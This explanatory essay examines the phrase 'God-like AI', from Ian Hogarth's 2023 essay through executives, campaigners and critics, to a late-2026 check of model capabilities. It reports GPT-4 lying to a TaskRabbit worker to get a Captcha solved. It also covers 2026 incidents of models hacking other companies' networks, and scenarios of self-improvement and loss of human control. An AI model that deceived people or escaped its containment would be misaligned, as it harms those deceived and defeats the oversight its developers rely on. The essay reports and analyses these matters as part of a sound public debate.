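# "God-like AI": the description of advanced AI as building a god, and its critics

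## What did Ian Hogarth mean by "God-like AI"?

"God-like AI" means a hypothetical computer system that would far exceed human intelligence and act on the world without human supervision. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, popularised the phrase in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay the Financial Times published on 13 April 2023. He argued that a few private companies were racing to build such a system, that they did not know how to do it safely, and that governments should slow them down. Company executives, safety campaigners and critics of the industry have also described advanced AI as a god, but they often mean something quite different. Hogarth does define the term, although he does not always keep to his definition.

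The essay opens at a dinner in an AI researcher's London flat in February 2023. Hogarth asked one of the guests how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI) was. Definitions of AGI vary, but it usually means an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, and Hogarth adds that it could produce new scientific knowledge. The guest replied, "It's possible from now onwards." Hogarth notes that other estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. He was angry that a handful of companies could make decisions affecting everyone alive with no democratic oversight.

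Hogarth counted himself among the people he was criticising. Since 2014 he had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, and he owned a small stake in Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. He also produced the annual *State of AI* report with another investor, Nathan Benaich, and some of the essay's figures came from that report.

Hogarth used "God-like AI" instead of "AGI" because, he wrote, "a three-letter acronym doesn't capture the enormity of what AGI would represent." He defined it as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. (Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all intellectual domains.) The comparison with a god rests on power and independence, and the definition doesn't involve worship, goodness or knowing everything. He stressed that no such system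 existed yet and that it was exceptionally difficult to predict when one would.

Hogarth wrote that God-like AI, if it did arrive, might bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Destruction is clearly an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Obsolescence is less clear, because people whom machines had outclassed at every job might still live well. Hogarth doesn't say whether he means that kind of obsolescence or a worse one.

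### One name for three systems

Hogarth's definition of "God-like AI" describes something more powerful than AGI, though he writes as if the term were simply a blunter name for it. AGI matches people in every area, while the system he defines far exceeds them and also runs its own development. In his last paragraph he goes further, imagining someone removing humans from the learning process altogether and creating a God-like AI "capable of infinite self-improvement". Elsewhere he remarks that much of the debate is about whether AGI, when it comes, will be God-like or merely "human level", which implies that "AGI" and "God-like AI" mean different things.

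This matters because evidence for one of these systems is often not evidence for the next. For example, Hogarth reports that OpenAI's models went from the bottom 10 per cent of bar exam results with GPT-3.5 to the top 10 per cent with GPT-4. That improvement bears on whether machines are catching up with people at human tasks, and so on AGI, but it has little bearing on whether a machine could direct its own development.

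Self-improvement requires a further premise, roughly that AI research is itself a human task, so a machine able to do every human task could take over the work of improving machines. This is plausible, but a machine could be good at AI research and still depend on people for chips, electricity and permission to run experiments. Infinite self-improvement requires the much stronger premise that each round of improvement always makes another possible. A system might rebuild itself twenty times and then stall because its hardware limited further progress. Hogarth offers no argument for "infinite", and "open-ended" would have made his point just as well.

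Some of Hogarth's fears, however, don't depend on AI becoming god-like. He points out that an AI with superhuman skill at writing software could help to develop cyber weapons, and that the models of 2023 could already tell a user how to engineer a biochemical weapon. Refuting the idea of infinite self-improvement doesn't address these fears, and a model that breaks into a computer network doesn't prove that god-like AI is coming.

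### The case for slowing down

Hogarth's argument starts from the growth in computing power and funding. By his figures, the computing power that developers used to train AI models had risen by a factor of one hundred million in ten years, or more than sixfold a year. He expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times as much as the largest models of early 2023. In 2012 there was one AGI start-up, DeepMind, with $23 million of funding. By 2023 there were at least eight organisations, with $20 billion between them.

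These figures only measure inputs. To show that the inputs produce ability, Hogarth relies on results like the bar exam and on a test that OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-4. The testers prompted the model to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Hogarth takes this as an early sign of active deception. The testers had set up the situation, which weakens the test as evidence of what a model would do unprompted, but by his account the model itself suggested the lie.

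The people building advanced AI knew it could be dangerous. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI the "number one risk for this century" in 2011, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the bad case in 2023 as "lights out for all of us". Hogarth gives three motives for going ahead anyway: they sincerely believe that success would be hugely good for humanity, they have persuaded themselves that everyone will be better off if their own organisation is in control, and they want a place in history. He bases this on public statements and private conversations, and readers can't check the latter. He doesn't include money among the motives, although a few paragraphs later he says it drives the race "for now". Both can be true if money determines how fast people do work they would have wanted to do anyway, but Hogarth doesn't explain this.

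Hogarth often heard American and European researchers worry that a Western slowdown would give China the lead. He replied that the Communist Party was unlikely to let a company build something more powerful than Xi Jinping, and that sanctions on advanced chips would stop China from racing ahead of DeepMind or OpenAI. Both replies were forecasts, and the case for slowing down depends on them more than the single paragraph he gives them suggests.

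Hogarth's argument centres on alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, which he calls "essentially an unsolved research problem". Programmers of ordinary software know why a given input leads to a given output. Hogarth writes that developers grow large models more than they program them, and that new abilities appear abruptly as the models get bigger. Nobody could therefore show in advance what the next model would do, whereas physicists before the first nuclear test had at least been able to calculate that the atmosphere would not catch fire. He considers what alignment teams had achieved by 2023 mostly cosmetic. For instance, GPT-4 declined to explain how to self-harm, but the version without alignment training would answer.

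To illustrate what might follow, Hogarth borrows an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The United Nations asks an AGI to deacidify the oceans and specifies that the by-products be non-toxic and harmless to fish. The AI develops a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone dies. This AI is cleverer than any chemist and can act on the whole planet, but it never improves itself, so the example does not depend on the infinity Hogarth mentions in his last paragraph.

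Hogarth also cites research for the 2021 *State of AI* report, which found fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the core AGI laboratories. The share of staff working on alignment was 2 per cent at DeepMind, about 7 per cent at OpenAI and 42 per cent at Anthropic. These figures support his claim that most resources went into making AI more capable, but they were two years old when he used them. They are also a poor way to rank the laboratories' effort, because a small share of a big laboratory can be as many people as a large share of a small one. Hogarth credits Anthropic with substantial investment in alignment but still concludes that it is "locked in the same race", so a better staffing ratio would not have satisfied him.

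### The remedies

Hogarth signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he regarded it as a first step. His own proposals go further. He wants God-like systems to be regulated like gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new properties. That research faces strict international rules, and moratoria have at times halted it after laboratory accidents. He wants narrowly useful AI to be regulated like new drugs, which go through clinical trials under a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

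The comparison is apt in one respect, because a dangerous virus can escape during the experiment, before there is any product to test, and a God-like AI might too. But a regulator would have to know which regime applied before anyone had built the system, and GPT-4 fits neither regime because it is neither god-like nor narrow.

Hogarth illustrates the strict regime with a thought experiment called "The Island". Experts who want to build God-like AI work in a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, and any attempt to build it elsewhere is illegal. Nobody may sell a system outside the island until it is "provably safe". That condition is severe, given what he writes about alignment. If nobody can demonstrate what a large model will do, nobody can prove one safe, and the Island amounts to an indefinite ban on release. Hogarth may well have been content with such a ban,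 but he does not say so.

Hogarth's real-world precedent is CERN, the intergovernmental organisation that runs the world's largest particle-physics laboratory. He sees it as evidence that states can take the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research, and he would have supported a plan to turn the AI companies, including Anthropic, into something similar. But CERN's founders didn't have to buy out shareholders or give up a commercial product.

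Hogarth's more immediate requests were more modest. He wanted legislators to question AI leaders under oath about their timelines, obtain a complete record of the security issues found in testing, and invite independent experts to cross-examine the leaders. Laboratory staff should ask their bosses the same questions. The laboratories should coordinate or even merge, and OpenAI had already said in its charter that it was willing to "merge and assist". Governments could also regulate access to the newest chips, and he gave them until the end of 2023 to do it. He didn't expect to succeed, and thought the race would probably continue until a catastrophe alerted people to the danger. Others were still asking for a slowdown three years later. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence to 2040.

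### Claims about the machine, its makers and its users

Hogarth's statement that a God-like AI could transform the world is a capability claim, meaning it is about what a future AI system will be able to do. Test results, trends and arguments about physical limits can all be evidence for or against it. He also writes that founders want a place in history, which is a motive claim, about what the people building AI want or believe. The evidence for that is what they have said and done, because testing a model can't establish its developers' motives.

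An authority claim is about how far people do, or should, defer to an AI system. Hogarth's essay contains fewer of these. The closest is a tweet he quotes from Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, who doubted that it was wise to "deeply integrate LLMs everywhere in the economy" while nobody understood how they worked. (LLMs are large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT.) Hogarth also complains that companies decide for everyone without oversight, but this concerns the authority of the companies, which could be excessive even if their AI systems turned out to be weak.

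A founder may sincerely intend to build a god and fail, and users may treat a mediocre chatbot as an oracle. Ke Jie, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's program in 2017, said that it had become "like a god of Go". He could be right about its strength at that one game without anyone having to obey it. The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction among Hogarth's critics. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru warned developers against trying to build a god, while her institute dismissed existentially dangerous AI as "hype". These positions are compatible because someone can object to the attempt without expecting it to succeed.

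### From the essay to government

Two months after the essay, the UK government named Hogarth chair of a new body for AI safety research with an initial £100 million, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, 18 June 2023). He worked without pay, according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023), and told the magazine that the taskforce would put near-term risks first, such as cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens. A small team can test whether a current model helps with hacking, but it could not test a God-like AI that did not exist. The taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), argued in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop such tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework".

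He also had to sell his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He gave up a stake in Faculty too, though it fell outside the taskforce's scope, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. The sale price was the value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not benefit from later events. He stayed on at his investment fund, Plural, but agreed to keep out of its decisions on companies within the body's scope. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, reports that Anthropic's value went from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion. Hogarth called his choice "expensive", but the right one.

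The taskforce has since changed its name three times. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said the government put "Frontier AI" in the title in September 2023 to acknowledge the taskforce's role in evaluating risk from the most capable models. It became the AI Safety Institute after the summit Britain hosted that November. In February 2025 the technology secretary renamed it the AI Security Institute, and Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that responsibility for the institute was moving to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. It also announced a separate "AI Taskforce" under Lord Vallance, with a remit for growth and public services.

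Hogarth was still chair of the AI Security Institute in May 2026, according to The Star, although the official register, which dates from February 2025, lists his term only to 9 December 2025. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. It tests leading models before release but has no regulatory power. It cannot put executives under oath or close a laboratory, so it falls well short of what Hogarth asked for in 2023.

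The institute's concerns have nonetheless moved closer to those of the essay. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that "recursive" self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", and admitting that they "remain highly uncertain" whether AI capabilities will outrun human control. This is close to the scene in Hogarth's last paragraph, where people are no longer involved. But "recursive" means only that AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, and this process may still have a limit.

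## Who else says that AI companies are building a god, and what do they mean?

People who say that an AI company is building a god are usually describing somebody else's ambition. Elon Musk said it about Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. An unnamed OpenAI researcher said something close to it about colleagues, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said it about his rivals. These are mostly secondhand claims about motives, so their reliability depends on how well the speaker knows the other person. But Hogarth's definition was about what a machine could do, and safety campaigners tend either to use the comparison as he did or to use a different term.

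### Accounts of other people's beliefs

In April 2023, within days of Hogarth's essay, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson about long talks he used to have with Page while staying at Page's house. Futurism quotes him as saying that Page "wanted sort of digital superintelligence, basically a digital god, if you will", and as soon as possible. "Digital god" is therefore Musk's description of what Page wanted. He began the remark with "he really seemed to be", and he used the phrase loosely, adding "if you will".

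The wording became more definite as other people repeated it. In a tweet that Futurism embedded just below the correct quotation, Page himself tells Musk that he wants to build a "Digital God". Business Insider attributed the phrase to Musk but dropped "seemed" and "if you will". The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'* also attributes the phrase to Musk, but says Page told him outright that he hoped to build a superintelligence, which is more than Musk said in that sentence.

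Musk told the story again under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he dated the conversation to 2015 and said OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life-forms. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that he also testified to asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Sworn testimony counts for more than a talk-show remark, but this is still one man's memory of a private conversation a decade earlier, and he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out to the jury that Musk now runs a competitor, xAI. Musk had told Carlson that there were witnesses to the insult, but he didn't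 name them.

Even if Musk remembers the conversation perfectly, his story doesn't show that Page wanted a god. Business Insider reports that Musk believes Page thinks digital and biological consciousness deserve equal treatment. That would make an AI equal to a person, whereas a god would usually rank above people. If the story is true, Page wanted superintelligence soon and worried much less than Musk did about what would happen to people. That is already a serious charge, and the phrase "digital god" adds no evidence for it.

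In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes how Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." A researcher who was present told Hao that a group of people, "Ilya being one of them", believed AGI would bring about a rapture, which in some Christian teaching is the moment when God takes believers up to heaven. "Literally, a rapture", the researcher added, in the extract from Hao's text that Slashdot reproduces. The researcher, who is not named, was attributing the belief to Sutskever and others without claiming to share it. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) make this clear in the text of *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, but their subheading quotes the rapture remark directly above a passage about Sutskever, so a hurried reader could take the words for his.

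Two other sources confirmed to Hao that Sutskever commonly mentioned a bunker, but that doesn't corroborate the researcher's remark about a rapture. Sutskever gave a practical reason for the bunker, which was that governments would want the technology badly and the scientists would need protection. That doesn't fit well with expecting to be taken to heaven. The researcher may have meant that the group expected a sudden transformation of the world, or only that they talked about AGI with religious fervour. The word "literally" doesn't settle which, because people often use it for emphasis. A rapture is also an event, so the remark leaves open whether anyone in the group thought of AGI itself as a god.

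### One AI or many

*Mark Zuckerberg Sounds Off on Developing AI* (Rella, 28 June 2024) reports Zuckerberg's interview with the YouTuber Kane Sutter, known as Kallaway. Zuckerberg said it was "a pretty big turnoff" when people in the technology industry talked about building "one true AI". "It's almost as if they kind of think they're creating God or something," he said, adding that Meta wasn't doing that. He didn't say whom he meant. Siegler, in *Talking His Own Facebook*, took the remark as partly a straw man and partly a swipe at companies whose stated goal is AGI, with OpenAI "first and foremost".

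Valuetainment's *Mark Zuckerberg Criticizes Tech Companies for Trying to Create AI “God”* reports that Zuckerberg made the complaint when an interviewer asked why he believed in open-source AI, in which developers release key components of a model for anyone to examine, modify and build on. He answered that companies shouldn't hoard AI to build one central product, and that anyone who expects a future with many different AIs should want to get the technology out. People don't all use one app or buy everything from one business, he said, so he didn't expect one AI to win either. He uses "God" to mean a single system for everybody, and he objects to there being only one.

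Siegler thought this contradicted Zuckerberg's statement six months earlier that Meta needed "to build for general intelligence". The two statements are compatible, because a company can aim at general intelligence and still expect several rivals to get there too. Siegler also noted that open models suited Meta, and Zuckerberg has said, according to Fortune (2025), that Meta's business doesn't rely on selling access to AI models.

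By August 2026 he had stopped making fun of the idea. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August, he predicts that people will be using superintelligence within a few years, and warns against leaving it in the hands of a few individuals, companies or governments, or of the AI itself. He no longer uses the word "God", and the closest he comes is "a singular benevolent superintelligence". He says this cannot exist because people's values conflict, so any single system would have to put some values ahead of others and could not be benevolent to everyone. He would rather give each person an agent that shares that person's goals, and let the agents check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

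No single system could please everyone, but the same is true of governments, and some governments are still much better than others. The lawyer example also relies on a court, where both lawyers argue under the same rules before a judge who can stop them. Superintelligent agents competing in the wider world might have no equivalent.

Zuckerberg's bigger difficulty is recursive self-improvement. He accepts that an AI working on its own efficiency might get a hundred times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. It could then overtake everyone else combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". The comparison with phone apps didn't address this, since apps don't build better apps. He now hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at around the same time. He also wants Meta and others to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement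 while devoting "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals, though Meta would then be running the process he is worried about.

Zuckerberg told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people raise. His essay doesn't name the companies he disagrees with, but *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as advocates of the vision he was challenging.

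Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, doubted that anyone could control such a system. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* quotes him asking why Meta believed it could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He pointed to recent incidents in which AI models had hacked other companies. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that one of those models was Meta's, and that this news was only days old when Zuckerberg's essay appeared. Aguirre wanted governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development.

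Zuckerberg and Aguirre agree that superintelligence is possible and could be disastrous. Zuckerberg fears that a single party will control it, while Aguirre fears that nobody will. If Aguirre is right, distributing more copies doesn't solve the problem, because agents can restrain one another without any of them being under human control. The hacking incidents only partly support him. They show that developers failed to contain the models of 2026, but it takes further argument to conclude that nobody could ever control a much more capable one.

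### Amodei's plainer name

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids religious language. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he wrote that he was often put off by the way AI risk figures and company leaders talked about the world after AGI, as if it were their mission to bring it about single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see companies as unilaterally shaping the world, or to see "practical technological goals in essentially religious terms". Zuckerberg's complaint is similar, although Bloomberg's reporters put Anthropic among the targets of his essay. Amodei doesn't name the people he has in mind either.

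He separately objects to the term "AGI", which he calls "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype" in a footnote. He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

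Amodei lists what would limit such a country. Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, some questions lack data, chaotic systems stay unpredictable, and physics and the law rule some things out. Intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", he writes. He expects AI to help build better AI, but with less effect than readers might imagine. Hogarth wrote of infinite self-improvement, so the two differ about AI's capability as well as in tone.

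In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models and might be only one or two years from building its own successor autonomously. He also criticised "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk, arguing that prophecies of doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons as prophecies of salvation.

"Powerful AI" has the advantage of a long definition, and someone could check a real system against each item. But plenty of existing software is powerful by some standard, so a reader who missed the definition wouldn't guess that the term means something like millions of tireless Nobel laureates. Amodei's term can therefore make an astonishing forecast sound ordinary, which is the opposite of the problem with Hogarth's "God-like AI", a name that can make a modest advance sound apocalyptic.

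### What the campaigners call it

*The Compendium* (2024), a long statement of the case that AGI could cause human extinction, calls AI a god. In their summary, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue that an AI able to do every task a human can do on a computer could also do AI research. It would then quickly become superintelligent, and after that so powerful that it "is best described as a god compared to humans". The comparison is about power and doesn't imply that anyone worships the AI. The full text also uses the phrase "godlike AI" and attributes the danger to the system's power and autonomy, whatever its intentions. Leahy and his colleagues expect a god-like AI to reshape the world with the same indifference as humans who have driven other species to extinction without malice.

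Unlike Hogarth, the authors separate AGI, superintelligence and god-like AI into successive stages. This makes their argument easier to test, because a critic can accept the first stage and dispute the third, perhaps by citing the physical limits on Amodei's list. They also claim that "ideologically motivated individuals" are driving the race and that those involved believe AI will give extreme power to whoever builds it first. This claim about motives could be true even if the third stage never comes.

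Comparing AI to a god conveys the size of the gap in one word, which a list of properties can't do. But it gives legislators nothing to measure, and it raises questions about worship and benevolence that have no bearing on the authors' argument.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) rejects the term "human-level AI" because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. He uses the letters of "AGI" to define it as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. A program that beats everyone at Go lacks generality, and a versatile chatbot that needs constant supervision lacks autonomy, so neither is AGI. He wants developers to build "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it doesn't combine all three, and wants strict legal liability for those who do combine them.

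A regulator could do more with Aguirre's definition of AGI than with "God-like" because it identifies what to look for, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as "high". But it differs from the usual definitions, many of which don't mention autonomy, so two people could argue about whether AGI had arrived while talking about different systems. Aguirre also uses metaphor, describing superhuman AI as a second species and eventually "a replacement species".

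The best-known recent campaign uses the word "superintelligence". In October 2025 a statement organised by Aguirre's institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories who agree on little else, among them Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore. They didn't have to endorse a comparison with God to sign, although there is no evidence that one would have put any of them off. The word's drawback is that it mentions only intelligence. An opponent can reply that clever people are often powerless, and the campaigners then have to explain how a clever machine would gain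 control of anything.

ControlAI, a campaign group that counts more than 100 UK lawmakers as supporters, avoids that reply by defining superintelligent AI as AI that is "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A system that outthinks every scientist would be superintelligent on the usual definition, but might not be on ControlAI's if it were sealed in a laboratory. ControlAI's definition might also cover a less intelligent system that the usual one excludes, such as one that ran a great power's weapons and electricity grid. The definition directly addresses what politicians have reason to worry about, and it comes close to Hogarth's god without using the word. But a machine's power depends partly on what people connect it to, so nobody could tell from laboratory tests alone whether a model met the definition.

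### "This company is building a god"

As a claim about capability, "this laboratory is building a god" means that a leading AI company's work will produce a machine with god-like power. The relevant evidence is technical. It includes whether the company's models can do AI research without people, whether each generation speeds up the next or the gains shrink, and how much slow experiments and missing data hold the models back. Sutskever's bunker has no bearing on these questions. An executive's confidence is weak evidence, but it counts for something because executives see models that the public hasn't seen.

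As a claim about motive, the sentence means that the company's leaders want to build such a machine or believe they are building one. Their own words are the best evidence, especially words they didn't intend for publication. Musk's testimony about Page is evidence of this kind, but a letter from Page in 2015 would be much stronger evidence. Spending is evidence too. Zuckerberg has written that companies like his must commit most of their computing capacity to people's own goals, so figures for how much Meta devotes to AI self-improvement would help show whether it does.

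The authority claim is that people will defer to the machine, or that they ought to. Amodei raises the possibility that they will when he asks whether powerful AIs could invent a new religion and convert millions of people to it. Researchers could study how often users follow a model's advice against their better judgement, and which decisions companies and governments leave to an AI that no person can overrule. Zuckerberg rejects the view that people ought to defer, which he attributes to unnamed people who think that superintelligence, or the experts in charge of it, should decide what is best for humanity.

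Yet he conflates the two elsewhere in the same essay, arguing that once billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests", because people won't adopt agents they don't trust. Widespread use would be much stronger evidence that people trust the agents than that the agents deserve it, since a sufficiently capable agent might be very good at winning trust.

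## Is the framing hype that serves its users?

Critics who call God-like AI "hype" are usually making at least one of four complaints: the term overstates what AI can do, nobody could safely build a system so poorly defined, the term benefits the people who use it, or it distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a company can profit from a forecast that turns out to be right, and a badly wrong forecast can fail to distract anybody.

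### The critics' statement of March 2023

Hogarth wrote that Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) regarded existentially dangerous God-like AI as "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. He was describing a reply to the open letter he had signed. Gebru wrote the reply with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They issued it on 31 March 2023, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The open letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models.

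Hogarth's paraphrase is about half right. The line he quotes, that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices, does appear in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The four authors also use the word "hype", in a sentence quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agree there with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but complain that "fearmongering and AI hype" steers the debate towards the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds". That sentence doesn't mention raising capital, and "God-like" is Hogarth's own term.

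The accusation of self-interest is closer to what Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, said about a different statement, the one on extinction risk that AI scientists and executives signed in May 2023. Baker called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Hogarth's essay had already appeared by then, so Hogarth can't have been quoting Baker. Gebru's complaint in March was about exaggeration, whoever was doing it. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* quotes her as saying that claims of "human-competitive intelligence" cause one of the biggest harms of language models.

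### Hogarth's definition in late 2026

Hogarth defines God-like AI as a superintelligent system that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision, and can transform the world. He said in 2023 that no such system existed, so today's systems could fall short of the definition without refuting him. Checking how much of it they meet is still worthwhile.

The best evidence of superintelligence comes from mathematics. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem concerns infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which are spaces where lengths and angles make sense. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of such a space, must keep some smaller closed subspace within itself (the zero point alone doesn't count).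 One of Anthropic's internal Claude models constructed an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the formal proof passed three independent proof checkers, and that the formal statement matches the original problem, not the version for Banach spaces, where counterexamples already existed.

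The model, then, outdid every mathematician who had tried that problem, but superintelligence requires doing so in virtually all intellectual domains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

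The models did much worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when nobody can quickly tell whether a research direction was good. Formal proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check, so the invariant subspace result doesn't show that the same model has good judgement about anything else, and the superintelligence criterion is only partly met.

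The 27-hour figure measures how long the task would take a person, not how long anyone can safely leave the model alone. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27 hours anywhere from about 12 to 62. Progress is clearly fast, but ordinary work is messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

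Autonomous development is also partly met. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of research progress there. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also discloses that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

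In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress would follow. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second step could fail because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a million artificial researchers sharing one overbooked data centre would spend much of their time waiting. Davidson thinks the twofold speed-up rules out the most pessimistic views about this bottleneck, but he still calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". His analysis does not support the "infinite" self-improvement in Hogarth's last paragraph.

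A system that can't detect gaps in its knowledge still needs supervision to understand its environment. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, a "hallucination rate" of 59 per cent. On the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, the model guessed 59 per cent of the time instead of admitting ignorance, so the rate isn't the share of all its answers that were wrong. The firm's October article on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon put that model's rate at 11 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon's at 4 per cent, so frequent guessing isn't inevitable in leading models.

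Astra also led the firm's preliminary robotics test, which measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. The best models can now do most of its basic tasks. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This part of the definition is therefore also partly met.

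No AI has met Hogarth's criterion of having the power to transform the world, at least if the machine itself has to do the transforming. Hogarth doesn't specify how much change would count. AI models have broken into companies' networks, but human hackers, some of them teenagers, have done the same, and no model has done anything on the scale of Russell's ocean catalyst. Where AI is changing the economy, it is because people are deciding to use it, as they did with steam engines.

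The charge of overstatement therefore succeeds against anyone who says that God-like AI exists, but Hogarth never said so. It is much weaker against his forecast. "Human-competitive intelligence" is no longer imaginary, at least in mathematics and coding. Gebru and Bender (2026) restated the charge that September in *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review. They argued that the summer's hacking incidents resulted from poor security, and that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. The invariant subspace result, three months later, is hard to dismiss that way. Poor security does explain how the models got in, but they still broke in. Gebru and Bender's better point is that talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame from the company to its product. A company that fails to contain its model is responsible for the damage, however clever the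 model is.

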